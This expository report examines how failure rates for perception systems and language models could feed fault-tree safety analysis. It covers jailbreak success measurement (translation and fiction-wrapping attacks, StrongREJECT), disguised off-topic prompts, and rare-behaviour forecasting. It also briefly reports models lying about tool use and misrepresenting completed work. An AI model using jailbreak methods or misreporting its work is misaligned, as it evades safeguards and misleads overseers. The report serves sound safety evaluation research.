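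Defenders of elicited numbers reply that the alternative is usually an unstated guess. A company that releases a model has already decided, in effect, that the risk is acceptable. Writing down a probability for each step lets others see which one they dispute. The pilot traced a gap between 33 and 60 per cent to one question about hacking exercises, which researchers could study. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" would have let both groups agree without noticing that they meant different things.

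Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model can be useful for comparisons even when its totals are wrong. They recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which may be all a company needs to know. They point to weather forecasting, where combining several models gives better predictions than using one. But forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted the weather well, and AI risk models have no such record. Several models could also produce similar results because they use the same benchmarks, experts or version of Claude.

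There is therefore a stronger case for using these numbers to choose between safeguards than to show that a system is safe enough. An analyst can put an elicited probability into a fault tree and do the same arithmetic as for a camera. But to claim that the yearly damage will stay below a limit, a company would need an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound, because they add up only a handful of scenarios.

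## Can open-ended inputs be given a distribution?

Zhao's method needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In the HIP-LLM example, changing the mix of tasks more than doubled the model's failure rate. Engineers can record a profile for a car in motorway traffic. But people can type anything into a chatbot, and it is unclear whether anyone can predict how often each kind of input will occur.

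### What keeps a system inside its domain

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) describes a simple driving domain with three statements: the car is on a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and its speed is no more than 60 km/h. The car can check each statement using sensors or a map, and when one becomes false, it can hand back control or perform a risk-minimising manoeuvre. Once the driver has taken over, the software's errors no longer add to its failure rate.

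Developers restrict a language model in other ways. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describe the model's job. They also train the model to refuse some requests, and add filters that block certain requests or answers. People can still type off-topic requests, and either the model or a filter has to recognise them. A filter that checks requests before the model does must therefore handle whatever people type. Khlaaf's proposed domain describes an application more fully but doesn't remove this difficulty.

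The contrast with cars is partly one of degree. Shakeri acknowledges that the number of possible traffic situations can be infinite. Even on a motorway with a speed limit, a car may meet an unexpected object such as a mattress. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) adds that experts often describe a domain incompletely, and that some interactions between conditions, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to define beforehand. The paper proposes deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded combination of conditions becomes an anchor point, and a new combination counts as inside the domain if it is close enough to the anchors. Recording the same conditions again doesn't change the domain's shape, so the method shows which conditions a system has operated in but does not supply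 an operational profile, which would also need their frequencies.

That approach makes sense if a system performs similarly under similar conditions. A detector that works at 58 km/h will probably work at 59. Language models are less predictable. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test of one wording may therefore be weak evidence about similar wordings.

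### Users can search for failures

There is also a difference in kind. Unlike traffic, a person at a keyboard can keep trying requests until one works, then share it. If each attempt is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure probability of 0.0001 and 10,000 attempts, this gives:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

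A person who makes 10,000 attempts therefore has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The chance is 50 per cent after about 6,900 attempts and 95 per cent after about 30,000. At one request a second, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours. In BMW's illustrative example, a car meets a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours, so it would have to drive continuously for 57 years to meet 10,000 of them.

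The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure, but an average can hide large differences between requests. Two models could both fail on an average of one request in 10,000, the first because every request has a 0.0001 chance of failure, and the second because it always fails on one particular request in every 10,000 and never on the rest. Ordinary users would see the same number of failures from either model. Someone who repeated a single randomly chosen request 10,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing the first model fail and a 0.01 per cent chance of seeing the second fail. But anyone who found a bad request for the second model could make it fail every time.

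Real models fall in between. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without trying to get round their safeguards. When each model gave only its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. An engineer who saw only the single answers would have rated Llama and Qwen equally safe, and could not have told how many attempts a persistent user might need to get a harmful answer from either.

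### Forecasting failures too rare for the tests

Developers test a model on far fewer requests than it will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to bridge this gap by using small test sets to predict the worst results in larger ones. They estimated how likely each request was to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hadn't done so in testing. They then put the ten highest probabilities on a scale where, according to extreme value theory, the highest results from larger and larger samples should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a sample too large to test.

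The researchers checked these forecasts on sets of up to 90,000 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value for the most dangerous request in the larger set 72 per cent of the time. Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict results for 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time.

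Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecast was too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

To get from individual requests to the risk of a whole deployment, Jones and colleagues use a general version of the repeated-attempt formula:

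P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Researchers gave each request its own probability of success and found that the chance of at least one success can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed. But they drew the test requests and the later requests from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt. Their method can predict what happens when a model receives more requests of the same kind, but not which kinds will arrive.

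Another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to construct the distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to turn random numbers into strings of tokens (words and parts of words), which gives every possible prompt an exact probability. It then measures two costly faults, writing far too much and getting stuck in repetition.

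They reach the rare cases in stages. Suppose that one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer. The researchers generate more prompts from that region, find the most extreme tenth of those, and continue. If three such stages each keep one prompt in ten, and one in five of the final group crosses the limit, the probability is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

A direct sample of 200 prompts would probably contain no such case. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 tests, on models that include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution they chose, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates of faults in real use. Anyone can choose a distribution for open-ended inputs in this way, and it may help in comparing models, but an engineer who wants a number for a fault tree needs the distribution of what users will actually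 send.

### Can developers impose a narrow domain?

That distribution would be easier to estimate if a product could keep to one subject. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether a system prompt is enough. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants with specific jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, and ran them on 20 open models. Each assistant received questions that belonged to its job, unrelated exam questions that it should refuse, and the same exam questions disguised to look like part of the job. In English, four of the larger models performed as follows:

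| Model | Accepted requests within the job | Refused direct off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral kept to its domain best, but it also refused to help more than a quarter of the users it was supposed to serve. Qwen-3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 27B together failed to refuse about 12 per cent of the direct questions and 83 per cent of the disguised ones. The paper's text gives 71 per cent for the disguised questions, but in its results table 71 is the increase in percentage points. Prompts that referred the models back to their instructions improved refusals, by up to 41 per cent for Llama-3.3.

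The results from Lei and colleagues are a good reason not to treat a system prompt as a boundary, although the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better. An assessor who left off-topic requests out of the profile because the prompt forbids them would omit requests that the system often answers. Lei and colleagues also argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may fail in more serious ways. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a model may refuse dangerous requests more reliably than trivia.

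Domain certification offers a mathematical limit instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable language model with a much smaller guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The capable model proposes an answer. The guide, which never sees the user's request, calculates how likely it would be to write the same words. The system releases the answer only if the capable model's probability for it is not too many times higher than the guide's. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. For any answer y and any request:

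P(system gives y) ≤ 2^(k × N) × T × G(y)

Here G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer y, N is the answer's length in tokens and k sets how strict the check is. The limit follows from the rule because an answer can pass only if the capable model's probability for it is at most 2^(k × N) × G(y), and T attempts can raise the chance of getting that answer by at most a factor of T. The request does not appear on the right-hand side, so rewording it cannot raise the limit.

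Suppose a medical assistant's guide model gives each token of a ten-token answer about tax fraud a probability of one in a thousand, so G(y) is 10⁻³⁰. If k is 5 and the system makes only one attempt, the probability that it gives this answer is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ for any prompt.

The system also rejects good answers. Emde and colleagues tested a medical assistant against a set of off-topic answers. To keep the probability of every answer in the set below one in 100,000, the system had to reject 15 per cent of proper medical answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent. With a limit of one in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7 per cent. They estimate that a service with ten requests a second would need a limit of about one in a billion, close to the stricter setting, to keep off-topic answers to one a year.

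Even that estimate is optimistic, because the limit applies to each answer separately. A thousand off-topic answers, each just within the limit, could have a combined probability of nearly a thousand times the limit. The researchers would prefer to limit the total, but nobody can list every forbidden answer, so they check a finite sample. The guide can also approve an answer that fits the subject but not the question. In their example, "Once a year" is a sensible reply to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about showering. The certificate also doesn't cover dangerous advice within the permitted subject, such as a wrong dose. In a fault tree, the certificate could support a limit on the probability of specific off-topic answers under any operational profile, but other branches would still need measured rates.

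### Usage records as a profile

Developers already hold large samples of what people ask. OpenAI has tested whether it can use these samples to predict the failure rates of its next model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with one model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message and had the next model write the reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

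The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the outcomes were examined, although the method had been improved after the model's release. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate of prohibited content. When that rate changed by at least half, the forecasts had the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, had it right in 7.

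Simply assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. For example, harassment occurred in 63 of every 100,000 replies, while the simulation had predicted 37 and the previous model's rate was 56. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed substantially, beating the simpler forecast in 8 of 11 such categories.

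The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from a change in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging evidence for Zhao's view, since the profile was not the main source of error for ordinary conversations over a few months.

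However, the records include only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People who want to hide what they are doing may well choose Temporary Chats. Use also changes over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the system prompt during those periods. A more capable model may also attract requests that users didn't think worth sending to the old one.

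Rare failures are hard to detect even with this much data. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent. Their search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour could rule out only those that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming it catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. At 100 million replies a day, a service could produce almost 3,000 examples a day of a kind too rare to rule out.

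Outsiders cannot see these private records, but older public ones contain some of the same information. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 per cent are just a single greeting. Data on how people used chatbots two or three years ago are therefore a rough guide to how they use chatbots today, but a poor guide to how they use agents.

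### Evidence that would settle the question

For a bounded product such as a billing assistant, the company could settle most of this itself. It would need to randomly sample everything people sent, including off-topic requests, publish a forecast before each release, and compare it with what followed. If the forecasts stayed within a factor of three over several releases and a full year of seasonal changes, an engineer could reasonably enter the rate in a fault tree with that margin. Showing that the assistant meets a limit of one serious failure in 100,000 conversations would also take about 300,000 conversations without one, by the same arithmetic as in Zhao's billing example. Using ordinary code to restrict what the assistant can do would reduce the evidence needed.

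An open chatbot needs separate evidence for accidents and for deliberate misuse. For common accidents, OpenAI's study is a good start, but the forecasts would have to be consistently more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate, they would have to cover the excluded traffic, and outsiders would have to be able to check them. For rare accidents, a developer could use a million conversations to forecast a failure expected once in 10 million, then count the cases in the next billion. If the forecast is right, about a hundred should appear. A service with 100 million conversations a day would reach a billion in ten days.

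For misuse, it would be useful to record how many people try to obtain something dangerous, how many attempts they make before they succeed, and how both numbers change after each fix. If paid testers who are free to adapt kept needing about the same effort for months, an engineer could use a success rate for that level of effort. But if the effort needed dropped sharply whenever someone shared a new technique, last month's rate would be a poor predictor of next month's.

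## Which errors should count: raw rates and safety-weighted rates

An engineer who knows what inputs to expect still has to decide which failures to count. The German motorway study counted only safety-relevant errors, those that change the planner's safety decision. The usual scores for detectors treat all errors alike, and researchers who test language models have often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure. Either of these last two measures could mislead an engineer who used it in a fault tree.

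### What average precision leaves out

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A detector attaches a confidence score to each report, and an engineer who accepts only reports with high scores will usually get better precision and worse recall. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence thresholds, and researchers commonly use it to rank detectors.

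None of these scores depends on whether the object affects how the car should drive. A missed car 80 metres away in another lane lowers recall as much as a missed car directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that the same is true of false alarms. A detector that always reports a phantom vehicle just in front of the car gets roughly the same average precision as one that always reports it 30 metres behind.

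Suppose two detectors each encounter a million vehicles in 1,000 hours of driving at 60 km/h (these figures are invented). Detector A misses 2,000 and detector B misses 5,000, so A has the better recall, 99.8 per cent against 99.5. But A sometimes misses low trailers at close range, and 20 of its misses stop the car from braking when it needs to. Nearly all the vehicles B misses are more than 60 metres away, and only 4 of its misses prevent necessary braking. If one in five of these braking failures ends in a collision, A, despite its better recall, causes 4 collisions in 1,000 hours, while B causes 0.8.

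Average precision also has no unit of exposure. A score of 0.87 is neither a rate per hour nor a probability per encounter, so an engineer couldn't use it as the value for a basic event even if every error were equally dangerous.

### Weighting by distance and time

One remedy is to give each object a weight according to how close it is and how soon it could hit the car. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate three numbers between 0 and 1 for every vehicle in a scene. One depends on its distance now, one on how near it will pass if both vehicles hold their course and speed, and one on how long it will take to get there. Each number falls from 1 to 0 as the distance or time rises to a maximum that the engineer chooses. For the current distance d and a maximum D, for example, it is 1 − (d/D)². The three then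 combine into a single weight:

weight = 1 − (1 − distance) × (1 − passing distance) × (1 − time)

If the maximums are 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a vehicle 15 metres away that is pulling ahead gets a weight of 0.44, all from its current distance. A vehicle on an exact collision course gets a weight of 1.

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the vehicles the detector found, divided by the total weight of the vehicles present. If a detector finds the vehicle that is pulling ahead (weight 0.44) and misses the one on a collision course (weight 1), its ordinary recall is 50 per cent, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or about 31 per cent.

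Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied a weighted version of average precision to nine detectors on nuScenes, a public set of street recordings. They tried 1,500 combinations of the three maximums. Weighting changed the ranking in 567 combinations when a detector had to place a car within half a metre of its true position, and in 1,425 when the limit was 4 metres. The detector with the best ordinary score lost its lead in several combinations. In one at the 4-metre limit, it led another detector by 0.889 to 0.886 before weighting and trailed it by 0.926 to 0.929 afterwards.

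These gaps are tiny, and that combination had one of the largest changes in ranking. The study shows that the choice of score can change which detector ranks first, but not that the new leader would cause fewer crashes. The weights also depend heavily on the maximums. With the maximums above, a vehicle 15 metres away that will pass 3.5 metres to the side in six seconds gets a weight of 0.99. That is almost the same as the weight for a vehicle on a collision course, even though 3.5 metres is about the width of a motorway lane. Lowering the maximum passing distance to 5 metres reduces the weight to about 0.85.

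The assumption of constant speed and direction also fits cars better than pedestrians, who can turn or step off a kerb without warning. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore proposes a separate weight for pedestrians and other unprotected road users, based on how uncertain their movements are.

### Weighting by severity or by the planner's reaction

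Distance and time describe how likely a collision is, but not how bad it would be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) also takes account of an object's speed and size and the damage a collision could do. In one comparison of two detectors, this score showed a wider gap than ordinary scores did, because the traffic was fast and misses were therefore penalised heavily. *EPSM* (2025) combines the severity of a possible collision with the need to see the object, and adds errors in detecting lane markings.

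Philion and colleagues avoid choosing weights by hand. They trained a neural network on more than 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. They run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with those the detector reported, and compare the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D(plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the sum runs over the next few seconds. A perfect detector scores 0. Missing a car in a nearby car park barely changes the plan, so it adds little to the score. When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, the standard nuScenes score stayed about the same whichever vehicles they removed, but PKL rose when the missing ones were close or fast.

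People compared pairs of faulty detections for 75 scenes, chosen so that PKL and the standard score gave opposite rankings of which was more dangerous. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, people chose the detection that PKL ranked as more dangerous. Some left comments suggesting that they hadn't understood the task, and the study measured opinions about danger rather than actual crashes. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, whichever way it changes, so stopping for a phantom obstacle and failing to stop for a lorry could get similar scores, though the second will usually do more harm.

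More recent studies try to base the weight on something physical. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that PKL gives no interpretable physical quantity for a single error, and instead measures how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of that error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies simple geometric tests to the box a detector draws around an obstacle. A box that falls short on the side facing the car is more dangerous than one that falls short on the far side. This metric needs no access to a planner. The paper compares it with collision rates in simulated driving, which is better evidence than a survey.

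All these scores can help an engineer choose a detector, but few could go into a fault tree. Ceccarelli and Montecchi state that their weights are not probabilities, and an engineer can't tell from a safety-weighted recall of 93 per cent how many collisions to expect. Because a tree's events are binary, the engineer has to classify each error as dangerous or harmless, then count the dangerous ones.

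### Sequences of errors

That distinction is hard to make for a single image. A detector that misses a stopped vehicle in one image will probably find it a tenth of a second later, and the car can make up for the delay by braking slightly harder. This problem arose in the German motorway study, where the error count could be either three misses or the 17 frames over which they lasted.

MoSAFE, a method published in 2024, makes the basic event a pattern of errors over time. It works backwards from the collision. In the main example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a vehicle stopped 117.5 metres ahead. Braking gently, the car takes 15 seconds to stop, and its detector processes 150 images in that time. Whenever the detector misses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may speed up again.

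The developers calculated that even full braking is too late once these interruptions total just under two seconds, so fewer than 19 missed images out of 150 cannot cause a collision. A collision in the most severe class requires at least 36 missed images. A tracker between the detector and the planner links detections over time and assumes that a vehicle is still there for several images after it was last seen. The developers therefore worked out which patterns of misses would get past the tracker. Where the exact pattern was too complicated, they replaced it with a simpler one that covers every dangerous sequence and some harmless ones, so any error in the result overstates the risk.

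They checked the method on a complete set of driving software in a detailed simulator. For that car, their model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17 per cent of runs and 27 caused one every time. The prediction was cautious because they assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it failed to detect the vehicle. For this car, the basic event becomes "the detector misses the vehicle in at least 24 of 56 consecutive images".

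An ordinary miss rate gives almost no information about the probability of that event. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 10 per cent of images. If each miss is independent of the others, the dangerous pattern will occur in about one approach in 6 billion. If the detector instead misses one kind of trailer in every image, and one vehicle in ten is of that kind, the miss rate per image is still 10 per cent, but the pattern will occur in one approach in ten. Engineers therefore have to measure the pattern itself. MoSAFE's developers propose measuring it separately for each combination of conditions, such as vehicle type and weather, then weighting the results by how often each combination occurs.

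Working backwards in this way requires software that people can analyse. The developers can reason through a tracker and a rule-based planner, then stop at the detector and test it. They acknowledge that the method doesn't work for a system made mostly of neural networks, because the signals between its parts have no meaning that an engineer could specify.

### A rate that no longer belongs to the detector

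Weighting has a price, which the two invented detectors illustrate. At 60 km/h, a car that takes a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 35 metres to stop. At 130 km/h it needs nearly 120 metres, so many of detector B's distant misses become dangerous:

| Per 1,000 hours of driving | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All missed vehicles | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous misses at 60 km/h | 20 | 4 |
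| Dangerous misses at 130 km/h | 25 | 60 |

B is five times safer than A in slow traffic and more than twice as dangerous in fast traffic, although neither detector has changed. A planner that keeps a longer distance to the vehicle ahead could have a similar effect, because it has more time to recover from a miss and fewer of the same misses would count as dangerous.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based metric, accepts this limit. Its scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and engineers have to verify that planner before relying on the scores. Metrics that need no planner only partly avoid this problem. To find out whether such a metric predicts collisions, an engineer has to run a complete car, real or simulated, and the result is specific to that car.

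A company that supplies detectors therefore can't state one dangerous-failure rate for all its customers. It can report how often and for how long the detector misses vehicles at each distance and in each type of weather, and each carmaker can work out which of those misses would be dangerous in its own car. If a carmaker later changes its planner, it has to repeat that calculation, but the supplier's measurements are still valid.

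### Refusals and useful answers

Researchers who test language models have had a similar problem to the one with average precision. Many of them measured how often jailbreaks succeed by counting any answer without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) investigated a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43 per cent of the time. The published example seemed to show the start of instructions for a bomb, but when they tried to reproduce it and read the full answers, they found nothing usable.

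Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has another language model judge whether an answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is. After converting the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, they calculate:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal makes the first bracket 0, and so does the score. Gibberish also scores about 0, because it is neither specific nor convincing.

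To check this, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were too high by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's were too high by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while StrongREJECT's had a correlation of 0.85. Their explanation is that the jailbreaks that best overcome a model's reluctance also tend to make it less capable.

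A newer study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), shows how much results can still depend on the scoring. The researchers tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. Translation into less common languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time by the phrase search but 2.7 per cent under StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, falling from first place to last. In 31 of 50 final answers, one model had merely translated the request back into English.

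An engineer who entered 0.96 in a fault tree instead of 0.027 would overstate the rate of useful answers by a factor of about 36. The correction is not the same for every jailbreak. Under the same two methods, the rate for a jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of science fiction fell only from 66 to 37 per cent. A third method, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave that jailbreak a rate of zero and translation a rate of 63 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings to show which method was right, and they used a different judging model from the one Souly and colleagues tested. The translation result may also not hold for stronger models, which understand uncommon languages better and could give a full answer.

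### Usefulness is not severity

StrongREJECT is closer to a safety-weighted rate than a count of non-refusals is, but its score measures only the quality of the answer. Advice on writing an insulting message scores the same as equally specific and convincing advice on making a bomb. A convincing answer can also be wrong, and might then waste a criminal's time or injure someone who follows it.

Testers could weight each harmful answer by its severity grade, as carmakers do with classes of injury, but the result would depend on how much weight each grade gets. Suppose that in a million conversations, one model gives 90 mildly harmful answers (grade 1) and one extremely harmful answer (grade 5), while another gives 200 mild ones and nothing worse. If the grades count as 1 to 5, the totals are 95 and 200, and the first model looks safer. If each grade counts as ten times worse than the one below,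 the totals are 10,090 and 200, and the second looks far safer. Carmakers can base their classes on crash statistics that relate impact speed to injuries, but nobody has comparable data for text.

It is therefore better to give each grade its own rate, as with the disclosures of private data in Zhao's billing example.

### What happens after the answer

Every safety weight for a car relies on a model of what happens after an error. If the detector misses a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead, an engineer can calculate from the car's speed and brakes whether the car will stop in time. The same equations hold for every car of that type, whoever is inside.

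Some products built on language models have an equivalent. Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices and enter the details into its payment software. In a test of 10,000 invoices, the model makes at least one mistake on 300. Most of the mistakes are in the description of the goods, which the payment software ignores. The company can run that software twice for each invoice, once with the model's entries and once with the correct ones, and count how often the amount or the recipient differs. If there are 12 such cases, the rate for the fault tree is 0.0012 per invoice, rather than the raw error rate of 0.03. Philion and colleagues make the same comparison with a planner, and their result also depends on the rest of the system as well as the model. If the company starts requiring a person to approve large payments, for example, the rate of wrong payments will fall even though the model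 hasn't improved.

An open chatbot has no payment software behind it. If it states the wrong dose of a medicine, the same answer might reach a novelist, a pharmacist who will notice the mistake, or a parent with a sick child. The developer usually can't tell who is reading or find out what they did. For deliberate misuse, the developer would also need estimates like those SaferAI asks experts for, such as how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success.

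A StrongREJECT score doesn't provide safety weights. Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the results would not be dangerous. A high score shows that a model's safeguards have failed, but the answers may add little to what the user could have found online.

An engineer could skip these estimates by assuming that every harmful answer causes harm. At the harassment rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, the engineer would then estimate that a service with 100 million replies a day harms 63,000 people daily through harassment alone. That may be a valid upper limit, but it is too high to help decide whether the service is safe enough.

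The alternative is to end the tree at the model's answer, with a top event such as "the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent". A developer can test for that without knowing what users do next, and for the most dangerous subjects this may be the right choice. But the developer cannot compare the resulting rate with a limit on deaths or injuries per year. The rate is also only as reliable as the judgement of which answers are usable, and even experts may disagree about that.

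## Who decides that an output is harmful?

Engineers know that a detector has missed a pedestrian because a person has marked that pedestrian in the image. These labels contain errors too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four public image sets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. The original labels left out 41.5 per cent of all visible objects in KITTI and 11.1 per cent in Cityscapes. Many of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and KITTI's labellers had deliberately skipped parts of some images. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly recognised, the missing KITTI labels came to 2.4 per cent of the original total.

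People can correct such errors by looking again. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports 384 errors in the pedestrian labels of 1,497 KITTI images and estimates that the corrected labels miss only about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians. That is still too many to measure a failure rate of one in a million, but carmakers can avoid the problem on a test track, where engineers know that a stopped vehicle is blocking part of the lane because they put it there.

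For harmful text, developers start from a written policy that lists kinds of content and how severe each must be to count as unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy in its tests that places a remark that women have historically faced discrimination in the category "violence and hate" but counts it as safe because it is neutral information. Human raters apply the policy to a sample of outputs. They can't read millions, so a language model, known as a model judge, usually grades the rest. Zhao warns that new instructions or different raters can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

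### Why raters disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected an unusually large number of opinions on the same outputs. They had 123 people in the United States, from a range of age and ethnic groups, each rate the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, just over 60 per cent of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

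Safety experts labelled the same conversations. In 30 per cent of them, the experts considered the reply unsafe but most raters did not, and in 4 per cent the reverse was true. The failure rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the raters' majority vote. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, since the researchers chose these conversations to be provocative.

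Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a short set of readable rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had been abusive, although the task was to judge only the reply. Better training and quality checks can reduce such mistakes. The analysis appears to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so those raters may have made some of the mistakes.

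Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts accepted these replies, but the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough. The developers could clarify the policy, but that would require a value judgement.

Differences in values remain even when everyone understands the task. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol, which many people in Arabic-speaking countries would consider unsafe and most people elsewhere would not. Professional training doesn't remove these differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 replies from four language models, including GPT-5, to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply on eight factors.

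The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with three coherent but incompatible approaches to treatment: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and giving more weight to the person's culture.

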